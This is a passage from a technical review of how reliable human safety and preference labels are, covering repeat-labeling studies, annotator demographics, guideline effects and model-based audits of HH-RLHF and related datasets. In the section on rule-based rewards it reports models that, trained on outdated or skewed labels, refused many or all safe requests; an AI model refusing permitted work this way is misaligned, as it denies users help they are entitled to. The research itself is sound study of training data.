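The two-week experiment is somewhat better evidence that the inconsistency doesn't come from a few careless people. Each of its 16 annotators labeled 200 items twice and gave the same label both times on between 67.5 and 81.5 percent of them. The standard deviation was 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce about three. All the annotators were unreliable on these items, but none was much worse than the rest. In the PluriHarms analysis, the inconsistency ratio also varied more between themes than between people. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency,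 so dataset makers could not use them to predict whom to exclude.

Another objection is that training methods already allow for noise, since the Bradley-Terry formula treats each choice as probabilistic. An annotator who has an 85 percent chance of picking a particular label on each item will repeat their own labels on about 74 percent of items, the rate in the two-week experiment. A model can learn this annotator's real preference from enough examples. But someone with firm views on half of the items and no views on the other half would repeat their labels at about the same rate, and the rate alone can't distinguish these cases, as with agreement between people.

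Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it can be reasonable to train on weak preferences, but they object to treating every inconsistency as the same kind of noise. If people react to technical vocabulary instead of to what a user is asking for, their errors will all go in one direction, and a model may learn the same reaction. This argument is convincing in principle, although the evidence for it here is three pairs of prompts. Their other argument, that inconsistency makes harm ratings more permissive, is much weaker because the ceiling of the scale could explain the pattern.

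It's also uncertain how far these scores apply to preference pairs. If a person's ratings of two responses both drop by 20 points on a bad day, their preference stays the same. But a five-point change in one rating can reverse a preference between two responses of nearly equal quality. The inconsistency rates for PRISM and PluriHarms therefore can't be converted into reversal rates.

### Adding repeats to a new collection

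Measuring a dataset's intra-annotator agreement directly would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that annotators relabel 5 to 8 percent of their items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each costs $250. Those 500 repeats would estimate agreement to within about four percentage points.

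Repeats would be less useful for identifying unreliable annotators, which is one of the purposes Ghafouri and colleagues intend for them. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but with that few, each person's score has a margin of error of about 20 points. The best and worst annotators in the two-week experiment were only 14 points apart. A dataset maker who dismissed everyone scoring below 70 percent would mostly be dismissing people whose low scores were due to chance.

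## How changed questions, instructions and annotator groups change the labels

Teams that relabel a safety dataset usually also change the answer options, the written definition of harm, or the kind of people who do the labeling. Any of these changes can alter a label without anyone making a mistake, so researchers need to know how large the effects are before they blame the original annotators for a reversed label.

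### Rating responses or choosing between them

Researchers can infer a preference from separate scores for each response instead of asking people to compare the two. To test whether this changes the result, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, half helpfulness pairs and half harmlessness pairs. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 for "quality". At a different time, they saw both responses together and either chose one or said neither was better. Two students labeled each pair in both formats. The instructions deliberately left quality undefined, although a one-hour training session covered helpfulness, harm and invented facts.

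| Comparison | Same answer | Opposite preferences | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, preferences derived from ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, direct choices | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, ratings against direct choices | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

When a student's two answers differed, one of them was usually a tie. Only 12 percent of the answers reversed outright.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, but no student did the same task twice, so we can't tell how much of the 40 percent mismatch comes from the format. In the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, people changed about a quarter of their labels even though the questions stayed the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev also describe agreement between the formats as weaker than agreement within them, but this is true only after they remove the most disputed pairs.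 In the full data, changing the format altered no more answers than changing the person did.

They also asked whether the same pairs were ambiguous in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores differed by at least three points, as they did for about 10 percent of the ratings and 13 percent of the direct choices. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They infer from this that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the pair.

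That inference is too strong, because two students per pair are too few to identify the difficult pairs reliably. If a third of all pairs were contentious and two students disagreed strongly on a third of those, about 11 percent of pairs would count as ambiguous, which is close to the actual figures. If new students then repeated the same task in the same format, only a third of those ambiguous pairs would count as ambiguous again, which is not far above the overlap of 0.25.

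Dsouza and Kovatchev did not compare their labels with those recorded in HH-RLHF, so their study gives no reversal rate. Their data are public, so someone could calculate one by matching the pairs to the original files. The 360 harmlessness pairs are more than four times as many as Yeh and colleagues relabeled, though the students judged overall quality rather than harm.

Ratings and choices matched much more closely in Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). Annotators rated two responses on five-point scales and then marked one as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but could not call them equally good. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, compared with 0.55 for the students' ratings and choices. One likely reason is that the Nvidia annotators gave their ratings and preferences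 in the same task and could keep them consistent. Another is that the 0.90 compares averages over several people, in which individual quirks partly cancel out.

Even so, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. The same pair can therefore be labeled a tie in a dataset of ratings and a preference in a dataset of forced choices, without either label being wrong. Yeh and colleagues' "both are bad" option similarly turned some forced choices into rejections of both responses.

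Kappa for these preferences was 0.49 for the raw answers and rose to 0.88 after Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the pairs with widely scattered or near-zero preferences. Keeping the most similar answers raises agreement even when the answers are random. If five people choose between two options by tossing coins, at least three of them always match. The effect is weaker with six levels of preference, but 0.49 is still the better forecast of how well new annotators would agree with the old ones.

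In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), preferences derived from people's ratings differed from their direct choices on 58 percent of 500 comparisons. This isn't a reversal rate either, because it includes cases where one method gave a tie and the other a preference. The ratings must have produced many ties, since people gave so many responses the top rating.

More importantly, they found that the format can change which model looks better. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of several answers from the same language model. When people judged the results by choosing between responses, the choice-trained system led the unaided model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained system led it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the choice-trained system led by 4 points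 and the rating-trained system by 5. A claim that training on choices works better would therefore depend on having evaluators choose rather than rate.

Studies differ on whether ratings or direct preferences give more repeatable labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear advantage for either, but in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators agreed more when they compared pairs. They used the rating scale very differently. One person's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Turning ratings into preferences removes some of these differences, because someone who rates two responses 1 and 2 prefers the same response as someone who rates them 4 and 5. This may be why derived preferences did about as well as direct choices in the students' data.

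### Personal judgment or written rules

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two purposes for labels. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, and the labels work like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, people set their opinions aside and apply one view, which the dataset makers have written into guidelines. A sociologist studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

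Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other using only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
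|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

If new people from the same pool each labeled the posts once under the same instructions, about 26 percent of the labels would change when annotators gave their personal opinions, but only about 6 percent would change when they followed detailed guidelines. The short definition didn't reduce these changes at all, so adding a sentence or two about what "harmful" means would probably do little to stabilize the labels in a dataset like HH-RLHF.

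These rates describe agreement within each group. Röttger and colleagues do not report how many posts received a different majority label under the guidelines than under personal opinion, which someone replacing one kind of instruction with the other would want to know. Readers could calculate this from the published labels.

HH-RLHF doesn't fit either category well. Its instructions were descriptive, but only one annotator labeled each comparison, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds. Developers nevertheless train on the labels as if they expressed one consistent standard. Röttger and colleagues warn against collecting labels that neither show the range of opinion nor reflect a definite rule.

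BeaverTails is much closer to prescriptive annotation. If a new annotator reverses one of its safety labels, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't settle the case.

### Harmful to whom?

A question about harm can ask whether annotators find something harmful themselves or whether they think other people would. For *"Just a strange pic"* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated AI-generated images for harm. The images came from a collection of 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe pictures, and each annotator saw about 50 images. They gave every image one score for how harmful or offensive they found it themselves and another for how "any other people" would find it.

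About 79 percent of the annotators gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, 11 percent did the reverse, and 10 percent had equal averages. The typical gap was modest on the scale from 0 to 4. Men averaged 0.77 for harm to themselves and 1.13 for harm to others, while women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. About a quarter of the annotators scored harm to others more than half a point higher on average than harm to themselves.

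An annotator can consistently give two different scores here, because a person can be unbothered by a picture of a bloody accident and still know that it would upset someone who has survived one. The word "any" may also have encouraged annotators to imagine the most sensitive viewer. If one dataset recorded only the first score and a later one only the second, many labels would appear to have changed.

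HH-RLHF workers picked the more harmful of two responses without any instruction about whose harm counted. Considering harm to others instead of harm to themselves can change which response they pick, but only if the gap between the two kinds of harm differs between the responses. For example, suppose one response contains a joke about an ethnic group the worker doesn't belong to, and the other gives careless advice about mixing medicines. The worker might consider the advice more harmful to themselves and the joke more harmful to others.

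It is unclear which question would give more repeatable answers. Wang, Díaz and colleagues write that people rated harm to themselves more consistently, but they report a lower agreement score for harm to self (0.57) than for harm to others (0.66).

### When a developer changes the rules

A company can also make its own labels obsolete by revising its policy. OpenAI researchers describe this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). In one of their experiments, annotators ranked responses to users who had mentioned self-harm, and some favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other regions. Correcting such labels often means relabeling the old data or collecting new data, which Mu and colleagues call expensive and time-consuming.

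The policy in their experiments sets out how a model should refuse as well as when. For criminal requests, the best response is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. If a user asks how to build a bomb, a refusal that also explains the model's proper role counts as judgmental and scores lower. HH-RLHF workers had no such rule for choosing between two refusals, so some comparisons whose labels were close to random in 2022 would have a definite answer under this policy.

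Mu and colleagues also trained a model on outdated safety labels. It refused too many safe requests, and when it should have refused, it never used the refusal style the current policy calls for. A model trained on human labels collected under that policy used the style 94 percent of the time. The researchers don't describe the old policy or count the labels that changed, so the comparison doesn't show what share of labels reversed.

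The model trained in their first attempt with the current policy refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had ranked several responses to each prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal ranked as bad. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Relabeling wouldn't have fixed this, because every label could have been correct, and new annotators could have confirmed them all without revealing the problem. The researchers solved it by replacing some of the responses to safe prompts with refusals.

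Annotators do not usually record which rule they used to label an item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out. A developer who changes one rule therefore has to search for the items it applied to or relabel everything.

Researchers face a similar problem when they combine datasets with different policies. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), Mo, Wen and colleagues built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 items from nine safety datasets, including 4,425 from BeaverTails. They found that translating the old labels directly into a common list of 15 harm categories introduced mismatches and noise, so they relabeled every item. Three language models from different companies labeled each one, and the researchers accepted the result if all three agreed on both its safety and its harm categories. The models agreed on 20,133 items, and human annotators decided the other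 12,327. Mo and colleagues call the benchmark human-annotated, although people supplied only 38 percent of the final labels.

GuardZoo could show how many safety labels change under a new policy, but the paper's main text doesn't report this number. Any count would need to separate changes in judgment from changes in the categories. For example, Mo and colleagues merged hate speech with discrimination, so some category labels changed even though nobody read the text differently. Other items can change from safe to unsafe because the new policy covers more. Deleting a user's emails without permission breaks a rule for AI agents, but it may not fit any older definition of harmful content.

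Safety classifiers give indirect evidence of how a different policy changes the labels. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to detect unsafe conversations under its own policy, matched 70 percent of GuardZoo's safe/unsafe labels before training on GuardZoo and 88 percent afterward. Some of that improvement presumably comes from learning the new policy, but practice on similar material would have helped even if the policy had stayed the same.

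### Differences between groups of annotators

The best data on who finds what harmful come from chatbot conversations and AI images, not from preference pairs. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Excluding 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, left 104 ratings per conversation. A "yes" to any of several questions marked a conversation as unsafe, and the questions covered political bias and product endorsements as well as serious harm.

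Groups differed in how much their members agreed, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters ranked highest on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, while White raters ranked highest by the share who chose the most popular answer. A dataset maker who wanted to recruit from the most consistent group could therefore pick either one.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, report effect sizes for the 637 people who rated images for harm to themselves and others. They had recruited about equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. The figures below give the chance that a person from one group rates harm higher than a person from the other, where 0.5 would mean no difference:

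| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z higher than Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All these differences are statistically significant, even the tiny ones for age, because the dataset has almost 32,000 ratings. The gender and ethnic differences are smaller for harm to others, perhaps because people from different groups picture a similar general public when they judge it.

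To see what such an effect would do to yes-or-no labels, suppose that a share $p$ of women and a share $q$ of men call an image harmful. If ties count as half, the figure in the table would be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

A value of 0.55 then corresponds to a gap of 10 percentage points and a value of 0.57 to a gap of 14. Replacing one group with the other also makes old and new labels differ more often than they would if the new annotators came from the same groups as the old ones. The increase, relative to the average disagreement within the two groups, is

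$$(p - q)^2$$

For gaps of 10 and 14 points, that is only one or two percentage points. The disagreement within each group was much larger. Overall agreement among the 637 raters, corrected for chance, was 0.24. On an average image, the label depends much more on which individual gets the task than on which group that person belongs to.

The overall proportions of labels are more sensitive. If women call 40 percent of images harmful and men call 30 percent harmful, a dataset labeled only by men will have a quarter fewer images marked harmful than one labeled only by women. A model trained on the men's labels would probably be more permissive, even though the reversal rate includes few of the extra disagreements.

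Averages also hide images on which groups differ sharply. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another call an image harmful, replacing one group with the other adds 36 percentage points to the expected disagreement. Wang, Díaz and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the prompt contained the n-word. All the Black annotators who rated the resulting image called it safe, and all the others called it unsafe. With roughly 30 ratings per image, only about six of these annotators were Black, and the researchers chose the image for its contrast. Still, the result runs against the general pattern, in which Black annotators gave the highest scores for harm to themselves. Adjusting everyone's scores for the average difference between groups would have made this mismatch worse.

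Rastogi and colleagues estimated how often the choice of rater group would change the final label. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set and looked for images that were consistently unsafe in one and safe in the other. Raters who were South Asian, Latinx or Black flagged between 24 and 28 images for bias that other people rated safe, about 5 or 6 percent of the collection's 450 images of this type. Women flagged between 9 and 14 images of each type that men rated safe.

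Grouping raters by several traits at once revealed more than grouping them by one. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with raters outside the group. The ratio was 1.04 for all Gen Z raters but 1.39 for Black Gen Z raters. If Black Gen Z raters' agreement with other raters were 0.24, their internal agreement would be about 0.33. A second collection that recruited equal numbers of men and women, or of young and old people, could still include a different proportion of Black Gen Z raters.

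The effect of expertise is harder to assess. Raters trained in a safety policy had already labeled the images, and their majority vote marked 24 percent as unsafe. They did not flag many images that the larger group considered biased, but they agreed with it more on explicit and violent images. Rastogi and colleagues call the unflagged images "false negatives", which treats the public's view as correct, though a trained rater who follows a narrow definition of bias may be applying it perfectly. The researchers also favored images on which the trained raters were evenly split, so the majority votes were unusually close. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so either their training or their age and ethnicity could explain the gap between the groups.

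There are useful data on differences between countries, but few clear effect sizes. A second part of DICES has ratings of 990 conversations by 173 people in the United States and India, which would allow a direct comparison. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey in eight countries that found large differences in how harmful people considered sexually explicit language. People in all eight considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful. If safety preferences follow the same pattern, collecting labels in another country would reverse many labels on sexual content and few on the most serious crimes.

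Replacing people with language models changed the labels more than replacing one human format with another, at least with the small models that Dsouza and Kovatchev used. They inferred each model's preference from how predictable the two responses were to that model. Most pairs of models agreed closely, with kappas above 0.8, but these were often two versions of the same model. The models agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other, and the overlap between the response pairs that divided models and those that divided people was below 0.07.

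### Bad labels or different questions?

Arguably, a label has little value if it changes with how the responses are shown or how the request is worded. The graduate students judged the same responses for the same quality, so it shouldn't matter whether they saw them one at a time or together. Some harm ratings in PluriHarms changed when the same request was reworded, and they shouldn't have. People who use these datasets don't want a model to learn these effects of presentation.

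The opposing argument is that many changed labels are correct answers to different questions. The annotators who gave an image a 0 for themselves and a 2 for other people were answering two different questions. The hotline number was a good answer for one set of users and a poor one for another. A dataset maker who changes the policy should expect the labels to change, because unchanged labels would mean that annotators had ignored the new instructions.

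Both arguments are right about some labels, and an experiment could estimate how many. Researchers would randomly assign new annotators to the old or new instructions and compare both groups' labels with the originals. If 35 percent of labels reversed under the new instructions and 10 percent under the old ones, most of the reversals under the new instructions would reflect the changed question. If the rates were 35 and 33 percent, the original labels would be hard to reproduce under either set of instructions, and the new wording would explain few of the reversals. The direction of the reversals would also help distinguish the two causes. If the original labels were evenly divided on refusals that lecture the user, random inconsistency should turn about as many labels in favor of those refusals as against them, while a new rule against judgmental refusals should turn labels against them.

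Even this experiment would leave a difficulty with HH-RLHF, because the files don't record what each worker understood by harm or whose harm they had in mind. For someone training a model, this is nearly as bad as an error, since the model is trained on the workers' choices without information about how each worker interpreted the question.

Detailed guidelines avoid that problem by fixing the question in advance, which would probably make the labels much more repeatable. But the chosen question could still be the wrong one. Under a rule that any slur makes an image unsafe, new annotators would agree about the image from the n-word prompt every time, but their label would contradict the rating given by every Black annotator who saw it.

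## How many labels do models call wrong

The largest human reannotation of HH-RLHF covers 1,000 pairs, but models have scored all 160,800 pairs in its training set. Depending on the method, 15 to 39 percent of the labels conflict with the models' scores.

To find wrong labels, researchers have several reward models vote on which response is better, ask a language model to arbitrate, or search for labels that conflict with those of similar items. For benchmarks, some also use item response theory, which infers which items are faulty from the pattern of many models' answers. All these methods count labels that models disagree with. Some of those labels are errors, but others may be choices that many people would make again.

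### A vote by ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference over the ten models:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_w) - r_m(x,y_l)\big)$$

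The models' average score was higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one in about 25 percent of the training pairs, even though the models had been trained on those labels. In a dataset of summaries, the figure was about 15 percent.

One of the most negative averages (−5.86) is for a conversation where a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", while the rejected response suggests several sensible strategies. A pair of nearly identical questions about a running routine has an average close to zero.

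As a check, the researchers sorted a validation set by the average, divided it into groups of 500 pairs and had GPT-4 label the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16 percent of pairs in the lowest group, 54 percent in the group closest to zero and 96 percent in the highest. The lowest group is only about 3 percent of the validation set, and it probably contains many plain errors like the one about studying.

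But disagreement between people could account for the whole 25 percent. In the repeat by de Langis and colleagues, two new annotators made the same choice on about 62.5 percent of helpfulness pairs. At that rate, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would disagree with 25 to 37.5 percent of individual labels, even if nobody misread a response or clicked on the wrong one.

Ten models trained on the same labels also aren't ten independent checks on those labels. If most workers rewarded invented web addresses, all ten models would probably learn to do the same, and they would mark the label of a worker who checked the address as wrong. The committee of eight reward models that Yeh and colleagues used could share such biases too.

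The first version of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) came with the averages for HH-RLHF and GPT-4's validation labels, so anyone could compare them with new human labels.

### What "same" and "opposite" mean in CHH-RLHF

To make CHH-RLHF, a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. They called a pair "same" if GPT-4 picked the chosen response at least three times. The paper defines "opposite" with the same wording, which must be a misprint, because the category makes sense only if GPT-4 picked the *rejected* response at least three times.

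On that reading, the training data have 51,714 "same" pairs and 20,938 "opposite" pairs, so GPT-4 disagreed with the label on 29 percent of the pairs where it had a clear preference. Its judgments split two to two on another 2,368 pairs, which Liu and colleagues removed along with 1,236 toxic, repetitive or empty ones.

These counts add up to 76,256 pairs, less than half of HH-RLHF's training set. Harmlessness pairs seem to be rare among them. Liu and colleagues removed only 634 training pairs because the chosen response was toxic, compared with 903 of the 2,307 pairs in the harmlessness test set. The 29 percent therefore mostly describes helpfulness labels. The separate test sets are more informative:

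| Test set | Same | Opposite | Share opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 799 | 485 | 38% |
| Helpfulness, earliest model | 1,706 | 539 | 24% |
| Helpfulness, responses selected by a reward model | 1,764 | 827 | 32% |
| Helpfulness, models updated during the project | 584 | 479 | 45% |

The rise from 24 to 45 percent fits Bai and colleagues' expectation that better responses are harder to tell apart. On the newest helpfulness pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance.

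However, GPT-4's prompt told it to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the workers judged one or the other. The prompt also always listed the chosen response first, so the 29 percent disagreement rate is too low if GPT-4 tends to favor the first response it reads and too high if it tends to favor the second.

Asking GPT-4 four times does not remove the effect of response order, because the order never changed. If GPT-4 had picked at random, it would have split two to two on 37.5 percent of pairs. Only 3 percent were split evenly, so it can have been choosing at random on at most about 8 percent of pairs. But consistent choices are little evidence of how close two responses are in quality, because a model can pick the same one every time for a trivial reason, such as its length, when the two are equally good.

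### Noise rates from 1 to 48 percent

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates for five datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags a label when a classifier trained to predict labels gives it a low probability. Cleanlab flagged 39.0 percent of HH-RLHF and 1.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF.

The comparison with HH-RLHF doesn't show that PKU-SafeRLHF's labels are 27 times more reliable, because Pan and colleagues appear to have treated every HH-RLHF response as a separate item labeled "chosen" or "rejected". They count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs. But those labels only make sense as comparisons. A polite refusal can be correctly labeled "chosen" in one pair and "rejected" in another. A classifier that sees one response at a time has no information about the other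 response in the pair, so it will assign low probabilities to many correct labels.

The experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF use a label for the severity of harm in a single response, which a classifier can often predict from the text. If the noise estimate uses the same label, the low noise rate mainly shows that severity is predictable.

The highest rate was 47.8 percent, for SHP, a collection of Reddit comments ranked by users' votes. When two labels are equally common, a classifier that has learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels, so the high rate may be due more to a poor classifier than to unreliable votes.

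### How Google's audit finds suspicious pairs

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used both similar items and a model arbitrator to audit HH-RLHF. The Google team began by finding, for each pair, the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They then showed Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, the conversation with both responses and recorded the probability it gave to the human choice. They repeated this with one neighbor at a time in the prompt, along with the neighbor's label, as a worked example. The effect of neighbor $j$ on pair $i$ is

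$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x$ is a conversation with its two responses and $y$ is the human choice between them. A negative value means that the neighbor's label makes this pair's label look less plausible.

Song and colleagues averaged the 15 values for each pair and compared that average with those of neighboring pairs. They flagged the 8,500 training pairs (5.3 percent) with the most extreme results in either direction. At the negative extreme, the model assigns the human choice an ordinary probability until it is given examples of how people labeled similar conversations. At the positive extreme, the model assigns the human choice a very low probability at first, and the examples raise it somewhat.

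Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's own models, then compared each flagged pair with the neighbor that contradicted it most. It received the recorded choices and judged whether at least one of the two labels was "objectively incorrect". It was instructed to put harmlessness above helpfulness and not to count toss-ups or pairs in which both options were poor.

In one example from the test set, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. One response suggests trying it to find out. The other advises against driving if the user feels drunk and offers to call an Uber. The recorded label favors the first response, and Gemini marked the label wrong. It is hard to think of instructions that would make that label right. The worker may have forgotten to pick the more harmful response.

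### What the arbitrator decided

| Labels that Gemini judged wrong | Random pairs | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Test set | 18.4% | 31.5% |

Gemini called labels wrong roughly twice as often in flagged pairs as in random pairs, but only the random pairs can be used to estimate how many labels it would call wrong in the whole dataset. Their rate of 14.9 percent implies about 24,000 of the 160,800 training labels. The flagged group contained 2,750 of these, or about 11 percent, so flagging greatly reduces the number of pairs to arbitrate but leaves most of the disputed labels in place.

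The 14.9 percent comes from 1,490 random pairs. In a separate sample of 350, the rate was 19.7 percent. Gemini compared the random pairs with their most contradictory neighbors, so it might have called more or fewer labels wrong if it had judged the pairs alone.

For the test set, Song and colleagues repeated the arbitration of the flagged pairs with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Any two arbitrators agreed on 60 to 68 percent of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48 percent. Gemini found a wrong label in 38 percent of the comparisons, Llama in 35 percent and Claude in 25 percent. Three independent judges with those rates would all agree on 33 percent by chance. If agreement means giving the same answer on whether a comparison contains a wrong label, the average kappa between two arbitrators is about 0.22. That is about as low as the kappa for human harmlessness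 preferences in BeaverTails, although the arbitrators saw only flagged material.

Most of the disagreement among the arbitrators must be about *which* labels are wrong, although Song and colleagues say that the arbitrators differ mainly in how strict they are. If strictness were the only difference, Llama and Gemini would also find an error in every comparison where Claude found one, and all three would agree on 87 percent of comparisons.

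A second arbitrator agreed with Gemini on only about half of the 191 test labels it called wrong. At least two of the three arbitrators called 118 test labels wrong, and all three called 38 wrong. If the same proportions held for random training pairs, requiring a majority vote would lower the estimated error rate from 14.9 percent to about 9 percent, and requiring a unanimous vote would lower it to about 3 percent. When the researchers reran 99 training comparisons, Gemini repeated its verdict on 91 percent of them.

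Other models tended to agree with the arbitrators. Three open models picked the rejected response in 35 to 39 percent of the whole test set, but in 73 to 83 percent of the pairs that Gemini called wrong and 87 to 95 percent of the pairs that all three arbitrators called wrong. The fairest comparison is with pairs that went through the same flagging procedure but that Gemini cleared. The models picked the rejected response in 53 to 61 percent of those, so the flagging accounts for a good part of the gap between the whole test set and the pairs called wrong.

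### Training on the disputed labels

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on the full training set and tracked how well it learned different labels. By the end, it preferred the chosen response in 71 percent of pairs in a clean comparison group, but in only 41 percent of the pairs whose labels Gemini had marked wrong. In most of those pairs it preferred the rejected response, even though it had trained on their labels.

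After 100 of 1,254 training steps, the model fitted the disputed and clean labels about equally well. Over the next 500 steps, the overall effect of training was to push against 57 percent of the disputed labels, compared with 37 percent of the clean ones. The model also learned the opposite of most disputed labels that Gemini had found in random pairs, so the flags alone do not explain the poor fit.

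This is good evidence that the disputed labels conflict with the general pattern in the data, but it doesn't establish that they are errors. Suppose 70 percent of workers prefer a refusal for a certain kind of request and 30 percent prefer an explanation. A model trained on all their labels would learn to prefer the refusal, and the labels of the 30 percent would look just as impossible to learn as accidental clicks.

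The researchers then trained new models on cleaned versions of the data:

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| Disputed labels deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, without an arbitrator | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% |
| Disputed labels reversed, or deleted if both labels in a comparison were wrong | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% |

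Repairing the training labels raised accuracy by 0.5 points on the original test set and 0.6 points on the repaired one. The gain on the original labels is more interesting because if Gemini had simply replaced human preferences with its own, the model would probably have become worse at predicting the human choices.

Still, the gains are small and somewhat uncertain. A second training run on repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, gained only 0.1 and 0.3 points. In a test with five runs for each version of the data, repair raised accuracy on the repaired test set by 0.15 points, about the same as the variation between runs on the same data. This test changed the data only for the last fifth of training, so repairing the data for all of training may help more.

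The effect was clearer on the 142 test labels that Gemini had reversed. Accuracy on them rose by 3.6 points in the five-run test, or about five more correct answers, and every run on repaired data scored higher than every run on unchanged data. The model trained on unchanged data already agreed with Gemini on 98 of the 142 pairs, so it had learned to pick the better response in most of them.

Deleting every flagged pair worked nearly as well as repairing the disputed labels, although Gemini had found nothing wrong with more than half of the deleted pairs. Gemini's verdicts therefore added little to accuracy. The study did not train a model after deleting the same number of random pairs, which would have shown whether even the flags were necessary.

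### Why the estimates differ

| Dataset | What counts as an error | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, training | Label is objectively wrong, toss-ups excluded | Gemini, random pairs | 14.9% |
| HH-RLHF, test | Same | Gemini, random pairs | 18.4% |
| HH-RLHF, training | Rejected response has the higher average score | Ten reward models | About 25% |
| CHH-RLHF, training | Rejected response wins at least three of four times | GPT-4 | 29% |
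| HH-RLHF, harmlessness test | Same | GPT-4 | 38% |
| HH-RLHF, test | Model picks the rejected response | Three open models | 35–39% |
| HH-RLHF, single responses | Label looks improbable | Cleanlab | 39.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Same | Cleanlab | 1.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Same | Cleanlab | 6.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Rejected response has the higher score | One reward model | 22.9% |

Most of the spread for HH-RLHF comes from how the models handled close pairs. Gemini could keep the existing label when neither response was clearly better. The reward models and the three open models had to choose a response, so they will contradict the label on about half of the pairs whose responses are equally good.

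Estimates for UltraFeedback, a general dataset labeled by GPT-4, vary with the method even though the dataset is the same. Pan and colleagues' figure of 6.1 percent concerns scores for individual responses. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the recorded preferences on 8,000 pairs. Because the two figures measure different things, neither can be used to check the other.

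Some cleaning methods do not estimate an error rate. *Clean First, Align Later* describes a common method that ranks pairs by the gap between their two reward scores and treats a fixed percentage with the smallest gaps as wrong. If a study using this method reports that 10 percent of labels are wrong, that figure is the percentage the researcher chose.

Gemini calls 14.9 percent of the labels wrong, which is compatible with the 41 percent reversal rate that de Langis and colleagues measured on helpfulness pairs. If new annotators reversed 90 percent of the labels Gemini calls wrong, they would need to reverse about 32 percent of the others to reach 41 percent overall. A rate like that is expected when the two responses in many pairs are about equally helpful. Correcting every label Gemini disputes would therefore not prevent most of the reversals.

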